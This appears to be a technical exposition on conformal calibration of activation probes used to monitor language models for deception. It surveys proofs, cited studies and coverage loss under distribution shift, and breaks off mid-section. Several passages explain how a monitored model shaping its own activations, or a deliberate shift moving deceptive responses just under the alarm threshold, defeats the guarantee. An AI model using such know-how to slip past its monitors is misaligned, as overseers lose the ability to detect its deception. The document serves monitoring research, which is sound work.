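# Conformal guarantees for activation probes when the monitored model can shape its own activations

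## Activation probes and the conformal coverage guarantee

An activation probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the numbers a neural network computes internally. Developers of large language models use such probes as monitors, for example to score how deceptive a response looks or how much a request looks like an attempt at misuse. Somebody still has to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s on, sets that threshold from labelled examples and gives a guaranteed error rate.

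The guarantee assumes, roughly, that the labelled examples and the later cases are interchangeable. For most classifiers, whether this holds depends on how someone collected the examples. With a probe, the assumption could also fail because the monitored model computes the probe's inputs and might come to compute them differently.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list somewhat. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, probes usually take activations from the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes inside live systems, describes this stream as a running sum to which every block of the network adds its output. The activations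 at one token and one layer form a vector *a* of perhaps several thousand numbers.

A linear probe turns this vector into a single number:

score = w·a + b

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts all scores by the same amount. Geometrically, *w* defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a response lies along it. A higher score means a more suspicious response.

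To find *w* and *b*, researchers run responses through the model, store the activations, and label each response as honest or deceptive. They then search for weights that give deceptive responses high scores and honest ones low scores. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, does this with the logistic loss. For a response with label y (+1 for a falsehood, −1 otherwise) and score s, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). It is close to zero when the score is large in magnitude and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in proportion to the magnitude when the sign is wrong. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters to minimise the average loss over all labelled responses, while the language model stays frozen. The linear version in that study consists of six probes, fitted independently at six depths between 30% and 90% of the way through the network.

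Probes take little data or computation. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025), which also calibrates its probes with conformal methods, reports that fewer than a thousand training examples are often enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes outperform language models used as classifiers with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can apply a mitigation instead of continuing the response.

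Probe accuracy varies widely between models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and passed 90% on versions of these trained for step-by-step reasoning. The same study found many separate directions that encode deception, from about 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others, so a probe's *w* is only one of many usable directions.

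Accuracy figures like these describe one test set at one threshold. They do not bound the error on the next response, but conformal prediction does.

### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. (The "full" version avoids splitting the data but refits the classifier for every candidate label.) The method outputs a prediction set, a list of the labels that remain plausible for a given case, instead of a single label. The user picks a target error rate α, such as 0.1, and the set should contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. For a probe, the steps are as follows.

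1. Train the probe on one batch of labelled responses, then leave it alone.
2. Take n other labelled responses, the calibration set, and compute a nonconformity score for each: a number that is large when the response's true label fits it badly.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new response, compute a nonconformity score for each candidate label, and put into the prediction set every label whose score is at most q.

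The nonconformity score can be any function of the response and the label. With a linear probe, the simplest choice for the label "deceptive" is the negative of the probe score, since a response with a high probe score fits that label well. For "honest", it is the probe score itself. Ashok and May instead use one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label. For the label "deceptive", this makes no difference here, because the method depends only on the order of the scores and both choices put the responses in the same order.

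The guarantee depends on the n+1 in the third step. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the naive choice would be the 90th smallest score, but the proof below shows that this gives coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula rounds 101 × 0.9 = 90.9 up to 91 and takes the 91st smallest score.

The formula gives no useful threshold when there are too few calibration responses. With eight responses and α = 0.1, q would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. By convention q is then infinite, so every prediction set contains every label. These sets satisfy the coverage guarantee but don't help distinguish one label from another.

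### The proof, and where exchangeability enters

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the nonconformity scores of the calibration responses, and let S be the score of the new response with its true label. Let k be the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and assume for now that no two scores are equal.

The true label is in the prediction set exactly when S is at most q, the kth smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below S, or equivalently, when S is one of the k smallest of the n+1 scores that include S itself. These equivalences hold for any numbers.

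*If the n+1 responses are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold each of the n+1 ranks.* It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, the coverage is exactly k/(n+1), so it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1).

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random cases as exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though those are not independent of one another. The assumption can be pictured as someone collecting all n+1 responses, shuffling them, and only then labeling the last one "new". If the new response comes from such a shuffle,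 its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores, assuming no ties.

The proof treats the probe as a fixed function, so the training and calibration data have to be separate. If a developer calibrated on the same deceptive responses that trained the probe, those responses would tend to score higher than new deceptive responses, because training pushed their scores up. The threshold would then be too high, and the monitor would miss more deceptive responses than the guarantee allows.

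Filtering the calibration set is a less obvious way to make the same mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the hidden states of language models and never filters the calibration set by whether the model classified a case correctly, because doing so would break exchangeability. A developer who threw out "odd" deceptive responses that the probe scored low would break it too. Choosing between two probes by their error on the calibration set also voids the guarantee; the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes this case as an exercise. For the same reason, developers need to choose the layer without using the calibration set.

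### An alarm from 99 deceptive responses

The guarantee proved above is for marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all cases, so it does not ensure that an alarm based on the prediction sets will catch deception. Suppose one response in a hundred is deceptive. A monitor whose prediction set is always just "honest" covers the true label 99% of the time. It satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing every deceptive response, because deceptive responses are too rare to affect the average much.

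The remedy is to calibrate each class separately. The procedure decides whether to include "deceptive" in the set by comparing the new response only with calibration responses that were deceptive. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − α within each true class. If all the cases are exchangeable, the deceptive ones are exchangeable among themselves, so the rank argument also applies within that class. For deceptive responses, coverage is the detection rate.

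Take 99 labelled deceptive responses and α = 0.1. The rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so q is the 90th smallest nonconformity score. Since nonconformity here is minus the probe score, the order flips, and the 90th smallest nonconformity score belongs to the response with the 10th lowest probe score. The rule becomes:

raise an alarm when the new probe score is at least the 10th lowest of the 99 calibration scores.

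If that 10th lowest score is 1.3, every response scoring 1.3 or more sets off the alarm. The monitor misses a new deceptive response only if that response ranks among the ten lowest of the 100 scores, counting its own and the original 99. Under exchangeability, the new response is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

An alarm therefore means that the prediction set contains "deceptive", though it may also contain "honest". If the developer also calibrates a threshold for the honest class, a response in the middle range can have both labels in its set. The 10% bound on misses holds for the rule that sounds the alarm whenever "deceptive" is in the set. Sounding it only when "deceptive" is the sole label would forfeit the guarantee, because a deceptive response with both labels in its set would count as covered but raise no alarm.

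Another practical advantage of calibrating within the class is that the share of deceptive responses in the calibration data need not match their share in real use. A developer can calibrate on 99 deceptive responses even if deception occurs once in a million conversations, as long as the deceptive responses in real use are exchangeable with those 99.

The bound limits how often the alarm misses deceptive responses, but not how often it flags honest ones. If the probe is pure noise, so that honest and deceptive responses get scores from the same distribution, the alarm still catches 90% of deceptive responses, but it also goes off for 90% of honest ones. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds for any score function, but that the score function determines whether the prediction sets are useful.

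A developer who cares more about false alarms can calibrate on honest responses instead. With 99 honest responses, raising an alarm only when a new score exceeds the 90th lowest calibration score keeps the false alarm rate at or below 10%, but doesn't bound the miss rate. One threshold can keep both rates low only if the probe separates the classes well enough.

Stricter targets require much more calibration data. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% takes at least 99 deceptive responses, and with exactly 99, the alarm must go off whenever a new score is at or above the lowest of their scores. A single calibration response with an unusually low score could then set the threshold so low that nearly every response triggers the alarm.

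### What the 90% is an average over

The 10% bound on misses is an average over both the random choice of new deceptive response and the random draw of the 99 calibration responses. But a developer calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. If the calibration set contained unusually blatant deception, the threshold will be too high for as long as it is used.

If the draws are independent and come from one distribution, and no scores are tied, the long-run detection rate given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1). In the example this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of the intended 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. There is a 46% chance that the threshold detects fewer than 90% of deceptive responses, and about a 6% chance that it detects fewer than 85%. With 1,000 calibration cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates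 suggest as a rule of thumb, the rate typically falls between 88% and 92%.

A developer who has only 99 calibration examples can lower the alarm threshold from the 10th lowest score to the 5th. This cuts the chance of a long-run detection rate below 90% to about 2.5%, but causes more false alarms.

This result needs more than exchangeability. If someone randomly draws 99 responses from a pool of 100 deceptive ones for calibration and treats the last as the new case, the sequence is exchangeable and the 10% bound holds. But once the 99 are known, the remaining response is fixed and the alarm either catches it or does not, so no stable long-run rate follows. Claims such as "this threshold, now installed, detects about 90%" therefore assume independent draws from an unchanging distribution.

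Users of a monitor would most like coverage for each individual input, meaning that any deceptive response, whatever it is like, sets off the alarm with probability at least 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain how this differs from average coverage with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the effect of a drug. The ranges might be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, if they are right for enough older patients to bring the average up to 95%. Similarly, a probe could meet its 90% guarantee exactly while missing every deceptive response of one kind, if that kind made up 10% of deceptive responses.

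Non-trivial coverage for each input is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, and state it for numerical outcomes, where any method with per-input coverage must give ranges of infinite expected length. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version for any set of labels, including a set of two. If no single input has positive probability, as with continuous measurements, then a method with per-input coverage for every possible distribution must include each label at every input with probability at least 1 − α. At 90% coverage, such a monitor would sound the alarm at least 90% of the time for any response, even a plainly honest one.

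The argument is that no finite sample can rule out that a given input x is an exception. We can imagine a second world identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, the case drawn is x with the label "deceptive". In that world x is practically always deceptive when it occurs, so the method must include "deceptive" in its prediction set for x with probability at least 1 − α. But a calibration set of n cases is almost never enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the probability of any event differs between them by at most nε. The method must therefore include "deceptive" at x with nearly the same probability in the real world, and the difference vanishes because ε can be arbitrarily small.

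Weaker versions are possible. A developer who fixes a few groups in advance, such as coding tasks and medical questions, can calibrate within each group and get coverage in each, provided every group has enough deceptive calibration cases. Guaranteeing coverage in all groups above a certain size, without naming them, is much harder. One crude method is to require 99% detection overall. This gives at least 90% detection in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of deceptive responses, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would be no more than a tenth of it. With 99 calibration responses, this again means setting the alarm threshold at the lowest score. Barber and colleagues show, for numerical outcomes, that no method does essentially better than this crude one. Later work such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts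 from these limits.

The basic guarantee is limited in what it covers, but it assumes nothing about the probe's quality. The miss rate stays at or below 10% even if the weights are badly fitted, the layer is badly chosen, or the labels have little to do with what *w* picks out. A bad probe produces more false alarms instead. The proof does assume that nobody arranges for the new case to differ from the calibration cases.

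*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) starts from the finding that an attacker can make the coverage guarantee fail in image classification by slightly perturbing the test images, because the perturbed images no longer come from the distribution that produced the calibration set. With an activation probe, the guarantee can fail without an outside attacker. The rank argument requires a new deceptive response to be equally likely to take any place among the 99, but the monitored model itself produces that response's activations.

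## What calibrated probes have been shown to deliver

When the monitored model doesn't influence its probe, researchers can test a guarantee directly by calibrating on some labelled cases and counting the errors on new ones. The error rates are usually close to their targets as long as the new cases resemble the calibration cases. But the targets are for different quantities, such as errors among all cases, errors among confident predictions, or false alarms per conversation, and a guarantee on one doesn't apply to the others.

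### Predicting the model's own answer

Ashok and May trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, to predict the model's answers. The model was classifying texts with chain-of-thought prompting, so it wrote an explanation before each answer. The probe reads the 18th layer at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. If the probe is confident enough, the system returns the probe's prediction and skips the explanation. Otherwise the model explains and answers as usual.

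On 27 datasets, covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact checking, this cut inference cost by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points on any dataset, and on average it rose by about half a point. It probably rose because the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model gets wrong anyway, so a misprediction sometimes helps. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated on every dataset of a task except the one they tested, inference cost fell by 81% and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

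The same method can give early warnings. For 83% of requests in a mix of malicious and harmless ones, the probe made a confident prediction about whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those predictions were right. Confident predictions about whether the model would break a required JSON format were less accurate, with accuracy as low as 84%. Probes predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong did hardly better than chance.

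The 84% is below the 90% that Ashok and May had set as their target, and their calibration rule does not rule this out. They present the standard conformal threshold but then use a different rule. It looks for the lowest confidence level c that satisfies

(cases with confidence ≥ c and a correct prediction) / (cases with confidence ≥ c) ≥ 0.9

on a held-out validation set. Confidence here means the probability that the probe gives to its top label.

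This rule is meant to control accuracy among the predictions the system acts on, which the standard guarantee does not do. Suppose a probe with two labels has 90% coverage on 1,000 cases, and 800 of its prediction sets contain both labels. Those 800 sets always include the right label, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 200 single-label sets, and only half of those would then be right.

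The rule that Ashok and May use targets the right quantity but doesn't account for chance. Nine correct answers in ten confident validation cases are enough to satisfy it, and a probe with a true accuracy of 80% has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of ten right. Searching over many values of c makes a lucky pass more likely. Their test results are good evidence about the datasets they tried, but the rule does not establish the provable bound on error that they describe.

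Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, works out what a valid bound on this quantity requires. He graded about 37,000 solutions that seven open models gave to school mathematics problems, and compared signals that predict whether a solution is correct, including a linear probe on the residual stream. He wants at most a share α of the accepted solutions to be wrong, with 90% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. His main procedure tries up to 20 thresholds and computes an upper limit on the error rate at each. To keep 90% confidence across all 20, each test may fail at most 0.5% of the time. At α = 0.1, a threshold can then pass only if at least 51 calibration solutions lie above it, and with exactly 51, all of them must be correct. Fifty are too few because, at a true error rate of 10%, 50 solutions would all be correct slightly more than 0.5% of the time.

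With 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, the procedure often found no threshold. When Balaji set the target at three quarters of each model's ordinary error rate, the procedure found a threshold in at most 10% of calibration draws for 15 of 21 combinations of model and signal. The probe was the best of the signals he compared. At an easier target, equal to the ordinary error rate, the probe let the system accept 1.8 times as many solutions as a signal built from token probabilities.

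When a procedure abstains this often, its guarantee is hard to interpret, because the guarantee can hold even if most of the thresholds it issues are bad. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds let through more errors than the target. Overall, it failed in no more than 0.3% of draws, far below the permitted 10%. The excess was usually small, with a median of 4–12% of the target, but an operator given a threshold would want to know how often the procedure abstains.

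### Sets of labels and sets of answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" statements are about things that do not exist, for example one placing the invented city of Staakess in the invented country of Marbate, so a model cannot have learned whether they are true. The probe combines three linear classifiers, one per label, and turns their outputs into probabilities. The nonconformity score of a label is

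(1 − (its probability − the highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

If the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, then "true" scores 0.25, "false" 0.75 and "neither" 0.8. The probe abstains when the prediction set is empty or holds more than one label.

The 90% coverage at α = 0.1 is an average over all three kinds of statement, so it doesn't bound the error rate for false statements alone or for statements that get a single label. Across 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, the three-way probe classified statements much better than two-label probes and generalized better to topics outside its training data.

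Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated the two-label probes on true and false statements and counted a statement as "neither" whenever the prediction set did not contain exactly one label. The probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false, instead of giving them the unusual scores the researchers had hoped for. This doesn't contradict the coverage guarantee, because the calibration data contained no such statements. A deception probe calibrated only on honest and deceptive responses would have the same problem with any third kind of response, such as a sincere mistake.

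Conformal scores can also be computed from internal states without training a classifier. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) samples 10 to 50 answers to each question and scores each answer.

1. At every layer, they apply the part of the model that normally turns the last layer into next-token probabilities. They do this once with the question in view and once without it.
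2. They measure how much more probable the question makes the words of the answer, and add this up over the layers.
3. They rescale the sum within each question and average it with the share of samples that gave the same answer.

A high result means the answer has strong support, so the nonconformity score is one minus the result.

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. Sampling limits how small α can usefully be. If the samples contain no acceptable answer for 12% of questions, no threshold can bring the error rate much below 12%.

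With a target error rate of 10%, the sets contained no acceptable answer for an average across five models of 8.7% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 8.9% on a set of medical exam questions. Wang and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, where the guarantee no longer applies. Their error rate was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for a method that uses only the model's outputs, and their sets were smaller, averaging 1.8 answers instead of 2.2. They present this as an empirical gain and do not claim that the guarantee holds under such a shift.

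### Controlling false alarms on average or with high probability

An alarm needs a bound on false alarms or on misses, and it often has to run while the model is still writing its response. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple monitor that computes a score after every step and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a fixed threshold t. A safe response counts as a false alarm if its score passes t at any step, so calibration uses the highest score in each response. The scores in the paper come from separate verifier models and token probabilities, not activation probes, but the calibration works the same way for any score.

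They compare two ways to choose t. The first is conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other kinds of loss. Let R(t) be the true false alarm rate at threshold t, and R̂(t) the share of the n safe calibration responses that raise an alarm. The rule picks the lowest t for which

n/(n+1) · R̂(t) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The term 1/(n+1) counts the new response as a false alarm. The guarantee is E[R(t)] ≤ α, where the expectation is over possible calibration sets. With 99 safe responses and α = 0.1, the formula allows nine false alarms on the calibration set. The threshold is therefore the 90th lowest score, the same as in split conformal prediction.

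The second way gives control with high probability. It replaces R̂(t) with an upper confidence bound U(t), which lies at or above the true rate R(t) with probability at least 1 − δ, and picks the lowest t for which

U(t) ≤ α

Then P(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. This requires a stricter threshold, which leads to more missed detections. Both rules can also control the miss rate if the developer calibrates on unsafe responses and picks the highest t that meets the condition.

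Conformal risk control requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold t rises. The false-alarm rate meets this requirement because raising the threshold can only remove false alarms. But the error rate among accepted answers can go up as well as down, because a stricter threshold may discard more right answers than wrong ones. Balaji notes that conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply directly to his problem.

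The two kinds of control need different amounts of data before they can give any threshold at all. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of activation monitors, gives the minimum for control with high probability. The most cautious threshold that m safe cases can support is the highest score among them. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the long-run false alarm rate at this threshold exceeds α with probability at most (1−α)^m. This has to be no more than δ, so m must be at least log δ / log(1−α). For control in expectation, 1/(n+1) must be at most α. The minimum numbers of safe cases are:

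| Target false alarm rate | In expectation | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Bounding the miss rate requires the same numbers of deceptive cases. Even with more cases than the minimum, the stronger guarantee allows fewer errors on the calibration set. With 100 safe cases and a 10% target, control in expectation allows nine false alarms on that set, while Gao's rule at 95% confidence allows four.

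Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral 7B wrote for MATH, a set of competition problems. A verifier scored each step of a solution. False alarm rates stayed within their targets for both models, and alarms on wrong solutions came about halfway through on average. The rules also controlled false alarms on two sets of harmful conversations. On the first, the monitor used a verifier trained specifically for this kind of detection and caught nearly all harmful responses. On the second, in which human testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, it used a general safety classifier and caught fewer than 80%.

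Signals that take less compute did worse. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier on Mistral's solutions with Mistral's own token probabilities, the detection rate at a false alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to roughly 50%.

They also calibrated for misses, which matter more to someone worried about deception. They know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models with a guarantee on the miss rate. In their tests on MATH, the miss rate stayed at its target, but strict targets led to high false alarm rates.

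### Alarms per attempt and alarms per task

A monitor's false alarm rate per attempt does not determine its rate per task, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per attempt, and an agent makes ten safe attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao points out that without independence it can be anything from 5% to 50%. The remedy is to calibrate on the highest score in each task and to count each task as one calibration case, however many attempts it contains.

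Gao applied this to AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the text a tool returns to an agent. An agent running on Qwen2.5 7B made ten attempts at each case. The monitors read the activations at the agent's first step after it received the planted text, and predicted whether the attempt would carry out the planted goal. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, reached an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. But at the threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, this monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% threshold it detected four.

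These figures are compatible because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts. A few safe attempts with very high scores barely change that average, but they determine the threshold if only 5% of safe cases may exceed it. Taking the highest of ten scores makes such outliers more common.

Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token, detected two of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and 20 at the 10% setting. At the 10% setting, it also raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that contained a safe attempt (18.7%). A monitor that combined activations with features of the text raised 15 (20.0%). If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test cases used different user tasks from the calibration cases, which may have broken exchangeability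 even though nobody was trying to evade the monitor. This small test covered one model and one kind of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

Activations helped more on two other tasks. Adding them to a simple text classifier raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% at the 5% false alarm setting. It raised detection from 61% to 72% when the task was to predict whether a model would refuse a request. Actual false alarm rates stayed below 5% on both tasks. The monitors still missed 36% and 28% of cases, respectively, despite AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.93.

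A frozen model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has read, so a sufficiently good text classifier could in principle match any probe that reads them. Probes are useful in practice because the information is easier to extract from the activations than from the text.

### Monitors that decline to set a threshold

In Gao's fourth setting, an agent operated a web browser, and the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87. But only 23 independent safe cases were available for calibration, and a 10% false alarm target required 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention, because a monitor that can't raise alarms has a false alarm rate of zero however well it detects unsafe cases. The 23 cases would have been enough to keep the expected false alarm rate at or below 5%, but with up to a 31% chance that the chosen threshold's long-run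 rate was above 5%.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the internal states of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and predicts whether the robot is about to fail. A threshold passes only if, with 90% confidence, the false alarm rate is at most α and the share of failures detected before they happen is at least β. In 14 runs on simulated tasks, with different random seeds or held-out tasks, between four and seven runs had no such threshold, depending on the target.

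In the remaining runs, both targets held on new episodes of familiar tasks. A standard conformal method, which always returns a threshold, met its false alarm target in only 57–71% of runs. Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was designed. The standard method controls false alarms only on average over calibration sets, so it should exceed the target in many runs, and abstaining removes the hardest runs from the other method's count.

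Controlling both rates also gives a bound on how trustworthy an alarm is. If a share π of episodes are failures, then

P(failure given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1−π)α)

For the robots, the lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct was between 58% and 71%, because failures were common. The bound is much lower for rare events. If 1% of a model's responses are deceptive, and the probe flags at least 90% of those (β = 0.9) and at most 10% of the rest (α = 0.1), the bound is about 8%, so as many as eleven in twelve alarms could be false.

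On tasks that were absent from the calibration data, the false alarm target held in 40–86% of the runs that had a threshold, and the early detection target in 57–90%. The standard method met its false alarm target in at most 21% of runs on these tasks. Abstaining offers no protection when the robot later faces unfamiliar tasks, because the decision to abstain depends only on the calibration data.

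## How coverage is lost when the model's scores move

The robot probe missed its targets on unfamiliar tasks with new inputs. A monitor can also lose coverage on familiar inputs if the model starts processing them differently. This second problem needs a different remedy, and the best-known remedy for new inputs does not help with it.

### What can differ between calibration and use

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A deception probe calibrated mostly on coding questions and then used mostly on medical ones would face covariate shift, provided that the same response to the same question would get the same label in both settings.

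Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, while the cases within each label look the same as before. For example, deception might become rarer without looking any different. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) handle this by reweighting the labels or by calibrating each label separately, in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. The alarm set from 99 deceptive responses already uses the second method.

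Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, describe the shift that matters most for a monitored model. In a score-mechanism shift, the questions stay the same but the model scores them differently because the surrounding context has changed. Fine-tuning the model after calibration could have a similar effect.

It matters whether someone chose the shift, as well as what kind of shift it is. Standard covariate shift assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance and does not depend on which calibration cases the developer drew, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. That assumption holds for a new group of users but fails when someone who knows the threshold picks cases that it misclassifies.

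### A limit on the loss

Any shift affects coverage only through the distribution of the scores. Let P be the distribution of nonconformity scores for the true label during calibration, and Q their distribution during deployment. For an alarm calibrated on deceptive responses, P and Q include only the scores of deceptive responses. The total variation distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

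Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof that this distance limits the loss.

1. Fix the calibrated threshold q. Coverage is then the probability of one event, that the new score is at most q.
2. By the definition of the distance, P and Q give this event probabilities that differ by at most d(P, Q).
3. This is true for every q, so it is also true on average over calibration sets. The average coverage under P is at least 1 − α, and therefore

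coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.05, the monitor still detects at least 85% of deceptive responses. The loss is additive, so it matters more for strict targets, where the same distance could raise a 1% miss rate to 6%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that doesn't require the cases to be independent or the calibration cases to share one distribution. Let R be the list of all n+1 scores, and let Rᵢ be the same list after the new case has traded places with calibration case i. Then

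coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) · [d(R, R₁) + … + d(R, Rₙ)]

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping case i with the new case leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the cases are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. In the simple setting above, the general bound is therefore looser than the direct one by up to a factor of two.

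"Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability" addresses gradual drift and shows how to reduce the loss of coverage by giving recent calibration cases more weight. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases and the weighted version covered 89.0%. Weighting works when the latest calibration cases resemble the new ones, so it can't help with a change that begins after calibration has ended.

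Barber and colleagues stress that the bound applies to the scores and not only to the raw data, which matters a lot for probes. A vector of several thousand activations can change so much between calibration and use that the distance between the raw distributions is close to 1, but coverage hardly falls if the change hardly affects w·a. A change too small to notice in the activations as a whole can greatly reduce coverage if it lies along *w*.

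The bound is hard to use as a safety margin because measuring the distance requires labelled cases from real use. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem. A developer with enough of these cases could recalibrate on them instead.

If the developer can show by some other argument that the distance is at most ρ, they can calibrate for an error rate of α − ρ instead of α. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) combines this kind of adjustment with reweighting for new inputs, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same distance bound to data that change in response to the predictor. In the example with 99 deceptive responses, allowing for a distance of 0.05 lowers the alarm threshold from the 10th lowest score to the 5th lowest. Once ρ reaches α, the bound can justify only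 an alarm that goes off for every response.

### Counting the cases that cross the threshold

The distance bound describes the worst case. Hu and Su also give an exact formula for the loss, which applies when each case has a score from both conditions. Let s₀ be a case's nonconformity score under calibration conditions and s₁ its score in use. Then

lost coverage = P(s₀ ≤ q < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ q < s₀)

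The loss in coverage is the share of cases that the shift in scores moves out of coverage, minus the share it moves in. Cases that stay on the same side of the threshold cancel, because they count the same before and after the shift. The formula needs no assumptions about the shift.

Suppose a probe raises an alarm at scores of 1.3 or more. A deceptive response whose score drops from 5.0 to 1.4 still sets off the alarm, while one whose score drops from 1.35 to 1.25 does not. The average change in scores is therefore a poor measure of lost coverage.

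This is also why it matters whether the shift is deliberate. An accidental shift with a distance of 0.05 may mostly change scores that are far from the threshold and barely reduce coverage, but a deliberate shift of the same size can reduce it by the full five percentage points. This happens if the shift moves 5% of deceptive responses from just above the threshold to just below it and leaves the others unchanged.

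### Models that see their peers agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su measured a loss of coverage in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone. The nonconformity score of an answer was one minus the probability the model assigned to it, and Hu and Su set one threshold for all four models at 90% coverage. The models then saw the same questions with six invented messages in which supposed peers all named the same wrong answer.

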